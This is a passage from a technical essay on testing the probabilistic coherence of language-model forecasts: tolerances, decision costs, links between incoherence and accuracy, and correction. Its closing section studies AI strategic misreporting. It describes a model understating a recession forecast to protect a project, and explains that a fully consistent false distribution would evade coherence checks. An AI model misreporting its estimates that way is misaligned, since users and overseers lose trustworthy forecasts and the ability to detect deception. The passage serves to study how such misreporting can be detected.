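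Kotawala's models wrote their probabilities as numbers. These answers lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee still holds if the samples are independent, but the answers vary far less than the allowance assumes. With a repeat noise of 0.03, the variance of one answer is 0.0009, so the allowance is almost 280 times too large.

The test also doesn't account for wording noise, since all K samples answer the same wording. With eight samples, the oversized allowance hides this problem. With 400, the allowance would shrink to 0.00125 for a complement pair, while a wording noise of 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the average squared distance. With enough samples, the test would reject a model whose only fault was sensitivity to wording.

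A tester who has measured the noise can do much better. If d is the amount by which a complement sum exceeds 1, and its noise is normal with standard deviation s, the wealth can be

E = product over all pairs of exp(λd − λ²s²/2)

The tester bets half the initial dollar on a positive λ and half on its negative, to cover leans in both directions. With s = 0.082 and a lean of 0.02, the wealth typically reaches $100 after about 180 pairs. That is similar to the fixed test with 200 pairs, and the tester can stop at any time. However, the guarantee now depends on the noise estimate, so if the real noise is larger than s, the false-alarm rate can exceed 1%.

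A monitor can also combine several kinds of check by averaging their wealth. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) use a sequential test for a different kind of coherence, whether a model's current prediction equals the average, under its own probabilities, of its predictions after more data. They run a separate test at each of many points and average the wealth, because the tests share data and multiplying would be invalid. If a monitor averages over five kinds of check and only one detects a problem, that check's wealth has to reach $500 instead of $100. At the growth rate in the last example, that takes about 55 more pairs.

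## Can a tolerance be derived from what incoherence costs?

A tolerance based on noise, such as the 0.21 in the last section's example, marks the point where a violation becomes too large to attribute to chance. Whether a violation of that size does any harm depends on the user. The alternative is to consider how much harm errors do in a particular use, and to allow as much incoherence as does little harm there.

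### A correction that helps whatever happens

Suppose a model gives Alder a 0.50 chance of winning and Birch 0.60. The nearest coherent answers are 0.45 and 0.55. A common penalty for forecasts is squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each answer and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

| | Alder wins | Birch wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
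| Stated: 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 |
| Corrected: 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| Saving | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The corrected answers do better whoever wins. Their total squared error is lower by 0.05² + 0.05², the squared distance from the original answers to the coherent set. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the two answers are plotted as a point, both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on the diagonal line of coherent pairs, and the correction moves the point onto that line at a right angle.

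De Finetti first studied this result, known as accuracy dominance, using squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under every continuous proper penalty, each incoherent set of answers has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and no coherent set has such an alternative. A penalty is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they really think. With squared error, someone who believes 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.60 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result holds even if the penalty is not a sum over separate events.

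It does require a proper penalty. Absolute error is not proper, and under it the pair above scores 1.10 if Alder wins and 0.90 if Birch does, the same as the corrected pair.

No other correction is guaranteed to reduce the squared error by more than 0.005 here. Any other correction's average reduction over the two outcomes, weighted by the corrected probabilities 0.45 and 0.55, is 0.005 minus its squared distance from that pair. The largest guaranteed reduction is therefore the squared distance between the original and corrected pairs, which gives a first tolerance based on avoidable error. If a user accepts an avoidable squared error of c per complement pair, the sum may differ from 1 by up to √(2c), which is 0.045 for c = 0.001 and 0.10 for c = 0.005.

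The actual reduction in squared error can be larger on a conjunction check. Suppose a model gives a recession a probability of 0.26 and "Alder wins and there is a recession" 0.31. Moving both to 0.285 reduces the total squared error by only 0.00125 if there is no recession or if Alder wins and there is one, but by 0.051 if Birch wins and there is a recession.

### Why less incoherence is better

De Finetti's division into coherent and incoherent gives no reason to prefer a small violation to a large one. One way to measure the degree of incoherence is by how much money a trader can force an incoherent person to lose. As before, the loss has to be divided by some measure of the size of the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999) proposed two such measures in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*. The rate of loss is the loss divided by the money the incoherent person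 puts into the bets, and the rate of profit is the loss divided by the money the trader puts in.

Take three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, and a ticket on each that pays $1. A model that gives every outcome 0.50 buys the three tickets for $1.50. The trader has to put up the other $1.50 of the $3 at stake and ends with a profit of $0.50, so both rates are one third. A variation on one of Schervish and colleagues' examples shows that the two rates can put models in opposite orders:

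| Stated probabilities | Rate of loss | Rate of profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The trader maximises the second model's rate of loss by selling it all three tickets for $1.45. But the trader's rate of profit is highest when it sells only the first two, which bring in $1.30 and tie up $0.70, for a profit of at least $0.30. The third ticket would tie up another $0.85 to earn $0.15.

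Another approach is to measure distance from coherence and work out what is gained by reducing it. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's probabilities more accurate. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, gives the example of someone who assigns 0.20 to heads and 0.20 to tails. Raising both numbers to 0.50 lowers the total squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, and lowers the guaranteed loss per unit staked from 0.30 to zero. Each step along the way reduces both. A model therefore benefits from moving closer to coherence in these ways, even if it never becomes fully coherent.

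Other ways of making the estimates coherent can increase their error. Changing 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.90 and 0.10 removes the incoherence but raises the squared error from 0.41 to 1.62 if the first event does not happen.

Even the nearest coherent answers are a good choice only for someone who doesn't know which answer is wrong. If the person in Konek's example knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time, they should leave heads alone and raise tails to 0.80. The expected squared error is then 0.32, compared with 0.50 for coherent answers of 0.50 and 0.50. Slightly incoherent answers of 0.20 and 0.794 would also have a lower expected error than 0.50 and 0.50. Likewise, a tester who has found one wording to be more reliable than another should correct the less reliable answer rather than average the two.

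### Does the choice of measure decide the ranking?

The two rates already disagree about which of two models is worse, and proper penalties can disagree too. Konek considers answers of 0.90 for an event and 0.20 for its negation. Suppose someone lowers the 0.90 by a tiny amount. The table shows how far they must lower the 0.20, as a multiple of that amount, to be sure of a better score:

| Penalty | Reduction needed in the 0.20 |
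| --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 0.89 to 2.00 times as much |
| Squared error | 0.50 to 1.13 times as much |
| Spherical (another standard proper penalty) | 0.38 to 0.85 times as much |

No such change is sure to improve both the logarithmic and the spherical score. If one measures accuracy and the other measures practical value, "closer to coherence" has no shared meaning across the two scores.

De Bona and Staffel use such conflicts as arguments against one of the measures involved. Konek requires a person's measures of accuracy and practical value to be similar enough that some correction improves both. Squared error is similar enough to each of the other two measures, but Konek does not fully defend the requirement.

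The better reply is to choose the measure based on the decisions at stake. Konek's objection to guaranteed loss shows why. Suppose someone must choose between two options on the same coin. Option F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while option G costs 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. G is better if the chance of heads is below one third. The true chance is 0.20, so G is worth 4.6 on average and F only 3.8. A person who assigns 0.20 to both heads and tails picks G if they use the number for heads and F if they use the number for tails. Moving both numbers to 0.50 removes any guaranteed loss, but the person then picks F, the worse option, whichever number they use.

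Insurance gives a simple way to average over many decisions. Suppose someone can insure against a $100 loss. If the price is $30, cover is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.30. Someone who acts on a stated probability x, and whose loss then happens, will have gone without cover at every price above $100x. Averaged over all prices from $0 to $100, the money they could have saved is

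$100 × (1 − x)²/2

If the loss does not happen, the average amount wasted on cover is $100 × x²/2. In both cases, the average is half the squared error times $100, so squared error is the right penalty for a user who gives every action threshold equal weight. The logarithmic penalty gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, and the spherical penalty gives more to those in the middle. Levinstein uses a theorem by Mark Schervish to make the same connection, showing that averaging the losses from decisions produces the accuracy measures philosophers already use.

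This makes the ranking depend on the user, which is reasonable because someone insuring against rare disasters and someone betting on close elections are harmed by different errors. It also lets us express incoherence as a cost in dollars. With $100 at risk, a complement sum that misses 1 by d costs at least $100 × d²/8 per decision on average, if the user is equally likely to act on either answer. For a miss of 0.10, that minimum is about 13 cents. By this calculation, a user who would accept an avoidable cost of $1 per $100 at risk could tolerate a miss of 0.28. That is looser than nearly all the published cut-offs, because the minimum cost grows with the square of the miss and is therefore very small for small misses.

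Babic raises the different problem that comparisons between incoherent agents are too sensitive to luck. In the earlier example of updating, evidence against an event moved estimates of 0.89 and 0.99 much further apart. Equally strong evidence for the event would have left them only half a percentage point apart. A model's violation today may therefore be a poor guide to its violation after new evidence. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) instead examine the plan for updating, and extend a Dutch-book argument to people who start out incoherent. The practical answer for a tester is to repeat the check when new evidence arrives.

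### How close is the decision to flipping?

A user who knows the action threshold does not need an average. Suppose a firm would lose $100 in a recession, and a model gives a probability of 0.26 for a recession and 0.68 for no recession. The second answer implies a 0.32 chance of a recession, so the violation is 0.06. If insurance against the loss costs $30, the threshold is 0.30, and the firm will go without insurance if it asks "will there be a recession?" but buy it if it asks "will the economy avoid a recession?"

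The decision flips because the threshold lies between the two estimates. If m is their midpoint and t is the threshold, the two estimates recommend the same action as long as

violation < 2 × |m − t|

The right-hand side is a tolerance. It depends on the decision, and the same answers can pass for one firm and fail for another:

| Price of $100 of cover | Distance from the midpoint, 0.29 | Tolerance | Violation of 0.06 |
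| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | Both answers favour buying |
| $30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | The answers conflict |
| $50 | 0.21 | 0.42 | Both answers favour not buying |

Li and colleagues failed a pair if both answers were above 0.5 or both were below it, which is the special case with a threshold of 0.5. The general rule also works for the total-probability and conditional checks, since each compares a direct estimate with one built from other answers. In the election example, a direct answer of 0.35 for a recession and a sum of 0.26 would lead the firm to different decisions at a price of $30, but to the same decision at $20 or $40.

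A flipped decision can cost little. If the true probability lies between 0.26 and 0.32, the wrong choice costs the firm at most $4 on average, when it pays $30 for cover against an expected loss of $26. In general, when the true probability lies between the two estimates, the expected cost of following the worse estimate is at most the violation times the amount at risk. A firm that can bear an expected cost of $5 per $100 at risk can therefore use a tolerance of 0.05 without knowing the price in advance.

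The proviso about the truth matters. If the real chance of a recession is 0.60, the choice of wording determines whether the firm pays $30 or faces an expected loss of $60. Both estimates are then badly wrong, and a coherence check can't show this. It also can't detect the error when a firm's two answers agree but are on the wrong side of the threshold.

Noise limits how tight such a tolerance can be. In the last section's example, the complement sum of a coherent model had a standard deviation of 0.082 with one wording. If the midpoint is 0.05 from the threshold, the tolerance is 0.10, and noise alone will trigger a warning 22% of the time. Even then, the two answers recommend opposite actions, so someone who has asked only once has a reason to ask again. Averaging each answer over five wordings brings the rate below 1%. A user can therefore set the tolerance from the loss an error would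 cause, but the noise determines how many times they have to ask to meet it.

### What incoherence cost on 1,770 bets

Kotawala measured losses on questions whose outcomes were known. The questions came in logically related sets, and a random draw assigned each question in a set to one of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano or Llama 3.3 70B. A program had already made each model's own answers coherent, so any remaining violation came from mixing models. Kotawala then compared the mixed answers with the nearest coherent set on 1,770 resolved bets, divided into quarters by their L2 distance:

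| L2 distance | Squared error saved by correcting | Gain in log payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Up to 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.004 to 0.154 | 0.012 | 0.123 |
| 0.154 to 0.545 | 0.054 | 0.221 |

The two rows without measured harm offer limited reassurance, because the first quarter had no violation to correct and the second had one of at most 0.004, or about 0.006 on a complement sum. Most tolerances that anyone would consider fall in the third quarter, which the study reports as a single average, so the results do not show where between 0.004 and 0.154 the harm begins.

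The rise in squared error is also partly automatic, because the correction must reduce squared error by at least the squared distance when the outcomes obey the assumed logic. The outcomes did not always obey it. On "A or B" questions, the correction raised squared error by 0.0027, though this could be chance. Kotawala suspects that some outcomes for these questions were recorded inconsistently.

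Betting returns are a more independent test because they depend on which outcome happened. Kotawala's bettor divides the stake among the answers in proportion to their stated probabilities, and the log payoff is the logarithm of the share placed on the winning answer. Correcting the probabilities before betting raised the log payoff by an average of 0.115 (95% interval 0.056 to 0.187), equivalent to about 12% more money per bet. The gain was 0.168 on the 1,252 bets with exactly one true answer. But it was only 0.006 (interval −0.003 to 0.017) for bettors who use one of two stricter rules, which make the stated probabilities coherent before betting.

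Incoherence is therefore costly mainly to someone who bets on the raw numbers, and part of even that cost comes from how the bettor rescales them. Suppose a favourite gets 0.90 and four rivals get 0.40 each, for a total of 2.50. Splitting the stake in proportion to these numbers makes the shares sum to 1 and puts 36% on the favourite. Subtracting 0.30 from each number instead gives the nearest coherent probabilities, which put 60% on the favourite and 10% on each rival. A bettor who uses these probabilities does better if the favourite wins and worse otherwise, and gets a higher average log payoff only if favourites like this win more than about 48% of the time.

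Kotawala's cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.22 may be worse at catching bets that lose money than the reported results suggest. The lower cut-off reportedly catches 91% of harmful bets and flags only 3% of the others. If so, a randomly chosen harmful bet should have a larger violation than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 88% of the time (0.91 × 0.97). Kotawala reports 77.5% when harm is measured in money and 97.4% when it is measured in squared error. The 91% therefore probably refers to squared error, which is tied to the violation by arithmetic.

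These results also come from mixtures of different models. When Kotawala mixed four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, the average distance was between 0.019 and 0.058, depending on the type of question, so a cut-off of 0.15 would rarely affect someone who uses a single model of that kind. Correction still improved the squared error of a panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by 0.012 on sets of exclusive outcomes. The panel's estimated gain in log payoff was 0.107, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.36.

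Correcting a set of answers takes about a millisecond once someone has written down how the questions are related. A user who can specify those relations has little reason to tolerate the direct harm from incoherence. But the corrected numbers can still be wrong, and Kotawala warns that they may be confidently wrong on the questions where the models' answers differed most. The user should therefore record the size of the violation before correcting it.

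## Do larger violations mark wrong answers?

Correcting a set of answers makes them coherent, but users still need to know how far to trust them. The size of the original violation might help, and users can measure it immediately, while the outcome may not be known for years. People can use coherence to choose a model if less coherent models are also less accurate, and to decide which of a model's answers to double-check if its less coherent answers are also less accurate. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the most coherent model could be the most accurate overall and still have its few violations scattered at random among its right and wrong answers.

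### Comparing models

Paleka and colleagues ran the first large test of whether coherent models forecast better. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o turned the questions into logically related sets, such as a question and its negation, and discarded sets that lacked the intended logic. It also rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid unrelated combinations such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

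The researchers tested 15 forecasters, built from eight models with and without written reasoning. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets covering ten kinds of check. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.50 to everything, because including them would have unfairly favoured the researchers' hypothesis.

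The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score, for the two metrics in the paper:

| Check | Site questions, arbitrage | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Complement | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
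| Total probability | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The paper highlights correlations above 0.9, but only one of the 40 correlations for individual checks is that high, at 0.92. The best of 40 results is probably partly luck, so the other three figures for the conditional check are a safer guide. At most 14 forecasters remained after the exclusions. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.86, but many of these forecasters shared a model, so they were not independent. The negative correlations for the complement check could therefore be due to chance, but that check alone is still not a sound basis for ranking forecasters.

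Of the four checks in the table, only the conditional one catches a cautious forecaster who always answers 0.50. That could explain why it predicted accuracy best, but not why the conjunction check also did fairly well.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among 15 newer models forecasting next-day stock returns. Ranking the models by guaranteed profit gave almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly, with confidence intervals distinguishing 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit but only 32 by Brier score.

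Some of this correlation is automatic, because incoherence adds squared error. The average guaranteed profit against Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.199, so its answers were on average at least that far from coherence in L2 distance. Making its 14 answers about a stock coherent would therefore reduce their total squared error by at least 0.04 on average, or about 0.003 per answer, which is noticeable when the best and worst Brier scores differ by only 0.019. Several of the models may also have seen the returns in training, which would have made them both more accurate and more coherent.

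The Brier score can give little credit for predicting rare events well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores about 0.149. A forecaster who predicts every 5% question perfectly and states the base rate for the rest improves only to 0.125. A check that exposes errors about rare events well could therefore correlate only weakly with the Brier score.

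### Does general ability explain the correlation?

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more coherent and better at forecasting. They also correlated Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and got 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. If ability as measured by MMLU were the only link between violations and forecasting error, the correlation between the two would be the product of each one's correlation with ability, so it could not exceed the MMLU figure for the same questions. For the conditional check, it did so on both sets of questions. With so few forecasters this is weak evidence, and some other ability, such as skill with probabilities, could still be the common cause.

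Coherence tends to improve with ability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models' changes in belief followed Bayes' rule, given the models' own probabilities. Agreement with the rule correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.906 and also rose with scores on four of six benchmarks. All the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text.

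But models of equal accuracy can differ widely in coherence. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but when the questions were reformulated, GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of them and GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. The relationship between accuracy and consistency also depends on which models are compared, because weak models can be consistently wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that the correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer to paraphrased questions was −0.51 among models of up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among larger ones.

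Comparing the same model under different conditions better separates coherence from ability. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested a different rule of probability, that a coherent reasoner's current estimate should not predict which way the estimate will move after further thought. The study found that models' high estimates tended to rise relative to their low ones. The stronger this tendency was, the worse the Brier scores on forecasting questions tended to be, even after controlling for the model, prompt and reasoning method. The study did not establish the same link for predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper.

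The reason coherence and accuracy go together matters a great deal to a developer who hopes to improve forecasts by making them more coherent, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to pick a model.

### Comparing one model's answers

Potash could compare violations with errors answer by answer, because every item had a correct probability. Each model had 130 total-probability checks. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of the violation and the error in the direct answer, followed by the average error in log-odds:

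| Model | Rank correlation | Error if violation is at most 0.1 | Error if violation exceeds 0.5 (number of checks) | Sum closer to the truth, violations above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) | 64% |
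| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) | 28% |

Errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times larger on the answers with violations above 0.5. The 2.2, for GPT-6.1 Sol, is based on only two answers, but the 4.8, for Grok, is based on 20. It is therefore reasonable to recheck an answer with a large violation, but the violation does not show which of the two estimates to use. When the estimates disagreed strongly, the total-probability sum was usually better than the direct answer for Gemini but usually worse for Haiku.

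Difficulty explains part of the relationship between violations and errors. The correlations combine items that state every number with items that use words such as "usually". Across the seven models, the direct answers had an average error of 0.09 on the numerical items and 0.69 on the verbal ones, and violations were mostly larger on the verbal items too. Someone who already knows which items are hard will learn less from the size of a violation than the table suggests.

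*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found the same problem when it measured consistency by whether AI agents took the same steps each time they repeated a task. Consistent agents were more often correct, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared tasks of similar difficulty. On the hardest tasks, three of the four models were more often correct when they were inconsistent.

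### How much is unavoidable arithmetic?

Let *a* be the log-odds of the direct answer, *b* the log-odds of the total-probability sum, and *t* the true log-odds. The triangle inequality states that

|a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|

The left side is the violation, and the right side is the sum of the two errors. If the violation is 0.5, the errors must add up to at least 0.5, so the larger one must be at least 0.25. Potash notes that this makes part of the correlation automatic.

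To estimate how large that part could be, suppose every item is equally hard and the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size. The rank correlation between the violation and the direct answer's error would then be about 0.37. Shared errors reduce this figure because they cancel out of the violation. GPT-6.1 Sol's errors average 0.34 and its violations only 0.08, so its two estimates share most of their error. The same calculation then gives a correlation near zero, but Potash found 0.62. Most of that correlation must therefore come from differences between items, some of which produce both larger errors and larger violations.

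Two of Potash's results don't follow from the inequality alone. First, every model's direct answers were less accurate on strongly incoherent items, even though the inequality would allow all of the error to be in the sum. Second, Gemini's errors were larger than the inequality requires. On the 25 checks with violations above 0.5, its two errors added up to 2.93 on average, while the average violation can have been no more than about 1.6.

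Even without any correlation, the earlier proof about guaranteed profit implies that at least one stated answer must differ from the true probability by at least that profit, whatever the true probabilities are. For example, if a model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60, at least one answer is off by 0.05 or more.

A similar calculation works for conditional answers. In the election example, the model gave a recession a probability of 0.35 directly, but its other answers implied 0.26. Suppose each of the five answers can move by at most *e*. The direct answer can fall to 0.35 − *e*, and the implied probability can rise to 0.26 + 1.1*e*. The two are equal when *e* is about 0.043, so at least one of the five answers is off by about 4.3 percentage points or more, and the real error could be far larger.

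### Wrong answers that pass

Passing a coherence check puts no such limit on the error. Suppose exactly one of three labels is correct. A model that gives each label 1/3 on every item is coherent but uninformative, and its total squared error is always 0.67. Another model gives the correct label 0.90 and the other two 0.10 each. Its probabilities sum to 1.10, so a ranking by violation would place it below the first model, but its total squared error is only 0.03.

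A model can also pass some checks by not committing to an answer. It could pass the logic test that Mohammad and Hasan used by answering "no" every time, as Qwen2.5-3B mostly did. They counted an answer as a verdict if its probability was at least 0.60 and at least 0.10 above the other answer's. Qwen gave a verdict on only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama gave one on 79.4% but had a violation on every problem. These two models were at opposite extremes of the four tested, yet overall accuracy across the four differed by less than ten percentage points. Mohammad and Hasan recommend reporting a model's violations together with how often it commits to an answer.

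Saturated readouts can pass in a similar way, as the checks on multiplied confidences showed. A low violation is more reassuring if the model's answers also vary with the evidence and the checks include some that constant answers would fail.

### Making a forecaster more coherent

If incoherence were the cause of poor forecasts, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their program generated related questions, collected the model's answers, and adjusted the whole set to be coherent using the arbitrage metric. It then returned the adjusted answer to the original question only. They also repeated the process, feeding adjusted forecasts into further rounds. These are the results on news questions after four rounds:

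| Forecaster | Failed complement checks | Failed conditional checks | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, uncorrected | 43% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Corrected with negations | 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Corrected with paraphrases | 44% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Corrected with both | 6% | 98% | 0.202 |

Using negations nearly eliminated failures on the complement check, but it made the forecasts less accurate and results on the conditional check slightly worse. Using paraphrases improved accuracy a little, as did using the total-probability rule, which lowered the Brier score to 0.173. With the total-probability rule, however, the model failed more complement checks (53%) and about as many conditional ones. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve either forecasting or performance on other checks.

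This is consistent with the theorem that correction reduces squared error whatever happens, because the theorem concerns the total error of the set and this forecaster kept only one answer from each set. Suppose a model gives an event 0.80 and its negation 0.40. The nearest coherent answers are 0.70 and 0.30. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.18, but the squared error on the first answer rises from 0.04 to 0.09.

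Correction moves an answer towards the model's answers to related questions, so it helps only if those answers contain useful information. GPT-4o mini's answers to negated questions may have been worse than its answers to the original questions. But *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports that making individual human judges' forecasts coherent improved their accuracy. The theorem predicts such an improvement when the score covers all the corrected forecasts.

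The experiment also shows that the correlation across models can fail to hold once someone optimises for coherence. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass these checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better. Small violations would then be weaker evidence of accuracy than they were for the models they tested.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Coherence checks are most appealing when accuracy can't be measured yet. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028 and built 3,000 sets from them. GPT-4o, reasoning before it answered, failed 49% of the complement checks and 66% of the conditional ones. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the next-day figure. On average, at least one probability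 in each set was therefore off by at least 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. We can conclude this without waiting for the outcomes, but it is only a minimum, and the real errors could be many times larger.

A conditional forecast can never be scored if its condition isn't met. For example, a forecast of how likely a recession is if Alder wins can't be scored if Birch wins. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand them.

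The conditional check can detect some misunderstandings of this kind. In the election example, the probability of a recession given an Alder win is 0.30, and the probability of both is 0.18. If a model confuses the two and answers 0.18 to both questions, its conditional answer implies a joint probability of 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.108, which differs from its stated joint probability by 0.072. But a model that ignores the condition altogether can pass the check. It could give 0.26, its overall probability of a recession, as the conditional probability and 0.60 × 0.26 = 0.156 as the joint probability, and all its answers would be consistent.

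Decisions often depend on causal questions, such as what would happen if someone imposed a policy. Potash found a case where a coherence check exposed a causal mistake. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate what share of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. It answered 0.6735, the exact share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. However, slow charging was more common on one production line, and combining the model's answers for each line gave the correct figure, 0.605.

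The evidence linking violations to error comes from questions with known probabilities or from forecasts that resolved within days or months. Long-range forecasts may fail for a different reason, such as a mistaken assumption that affects every related answer in the same way. Alexander gives the example of top human and AI forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%. A forecaster who gave 5% to that event and 95% to its negation would have passed the complement check perfectly.

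## Can incoherence reveal strategic misreporting?

Coherence checks might expose strategic misreporting, because a model that reports a number other than its own estimate has to keep that number consistent with its answers to related questions.

### One false answer or a whole false distribution

In the earlier example of the election between Alder and Birch, the model understates the chance of a recession to protect a project. It can falsify only that forecast, or also every answer that depends on it.

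| Question | Own estimate | One false answer | Whole false distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recession | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No recession | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Recession if Alder wins | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Recession if Birch wins | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Alder wins | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Birch wins | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Complement violation (recession) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total-probability violation | 0 | 0.16 | 0, apart from rounding |

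The single false answer fails both checks by the full size of the lie. To hide it, the model has to change its answers to all the related questions, and the tester can keep adding questions, such as the chance of a recession together with a Birch win. If each question comes in a separate session, the model has to arrive at matching false numbers every time. This difficulty is the argument for using coherence checks to look for misreporting.

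Some checks reveal misreporting much better than others. The tester could also ask how likely Alder is to win if there is a recession (0.69) and if there isn't (0.57), then average the two answers, weighted by the probability of a recession, to get Alder's overall chance. With the false recession probability of 0.10, the result is 0.58 instead of 0.60, a violation of only 0.02. The violation is small because the two answers are so similar that changing their weights barely changes the average.

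The argument against is that the model can produce all the answers in the last column with one rule, multiplying the odds of a recession by 0.32 and adjusting everything else to match. An honest forecaster would do the same after seeing evidence that is about a third as likely before a recession as otherwise. The false answers are therefore as coherent as the true ones, so no tolerance, however tight, can catch them. This holds across sessions even without memory of earlier ones, as long as the model applies the same rule in each.

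At the tolerance of 0.21 from the earlier worked example, a test with one wording would miss the single lie of 0.16 about three times in four. A test with three wordings and a tolerance of 0.12 would catch it about four times in five. But honest models also fail many checks. GPT-4o, which had no obvious incentive to misreport, failed about half of Paleka and colleagues' complement checks on long-range questions. If misreporting is rare, most warnings will come from models that are merely inconsistent.

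### Which patterns would be suspicious?

We can infer little about a violation's cause from its size, but we may learn more from how it varies. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts, have learned to agree with users, or be pursuing a goal that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. They call the answer strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and selects the answer for that reason.

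A violation that persists when the tester rewords the questions is suspicious, because noise should average out across wordings and a deliberate false number should not. However, Potash found clear, persistent incoherence in four of seven models on invented problems that gave them no reason to mislead anyone. A harmless phrase can also cause persistent incoherence if it appears in every wording, as the stray remark about "around 70%" did in the stock forecasts.

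Violations that always go in the same direction on one subject are more suspicious, because they could mean that the model is misreporting strategically. But they can also have an innocent cause. On the verbal versions of Potash's items about several linked facts, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were lower than its total-probability sums by an average of 0.32 in log-odds, or about 8 percentage points near one half. Its average violation on these items was 0.64, compared with 0.075 on verbal items about diagnosing a fault. Claude Haiku 5.5 leaned the other way, by 0.22, on the linked-fact items that stated every number. All the names in these items were invented, so a likelier cause than strategic misreporting is that the models combine linked facts badly. A tester should compare subjects of similar difficulty before concluding that a consistent lean is strategic.

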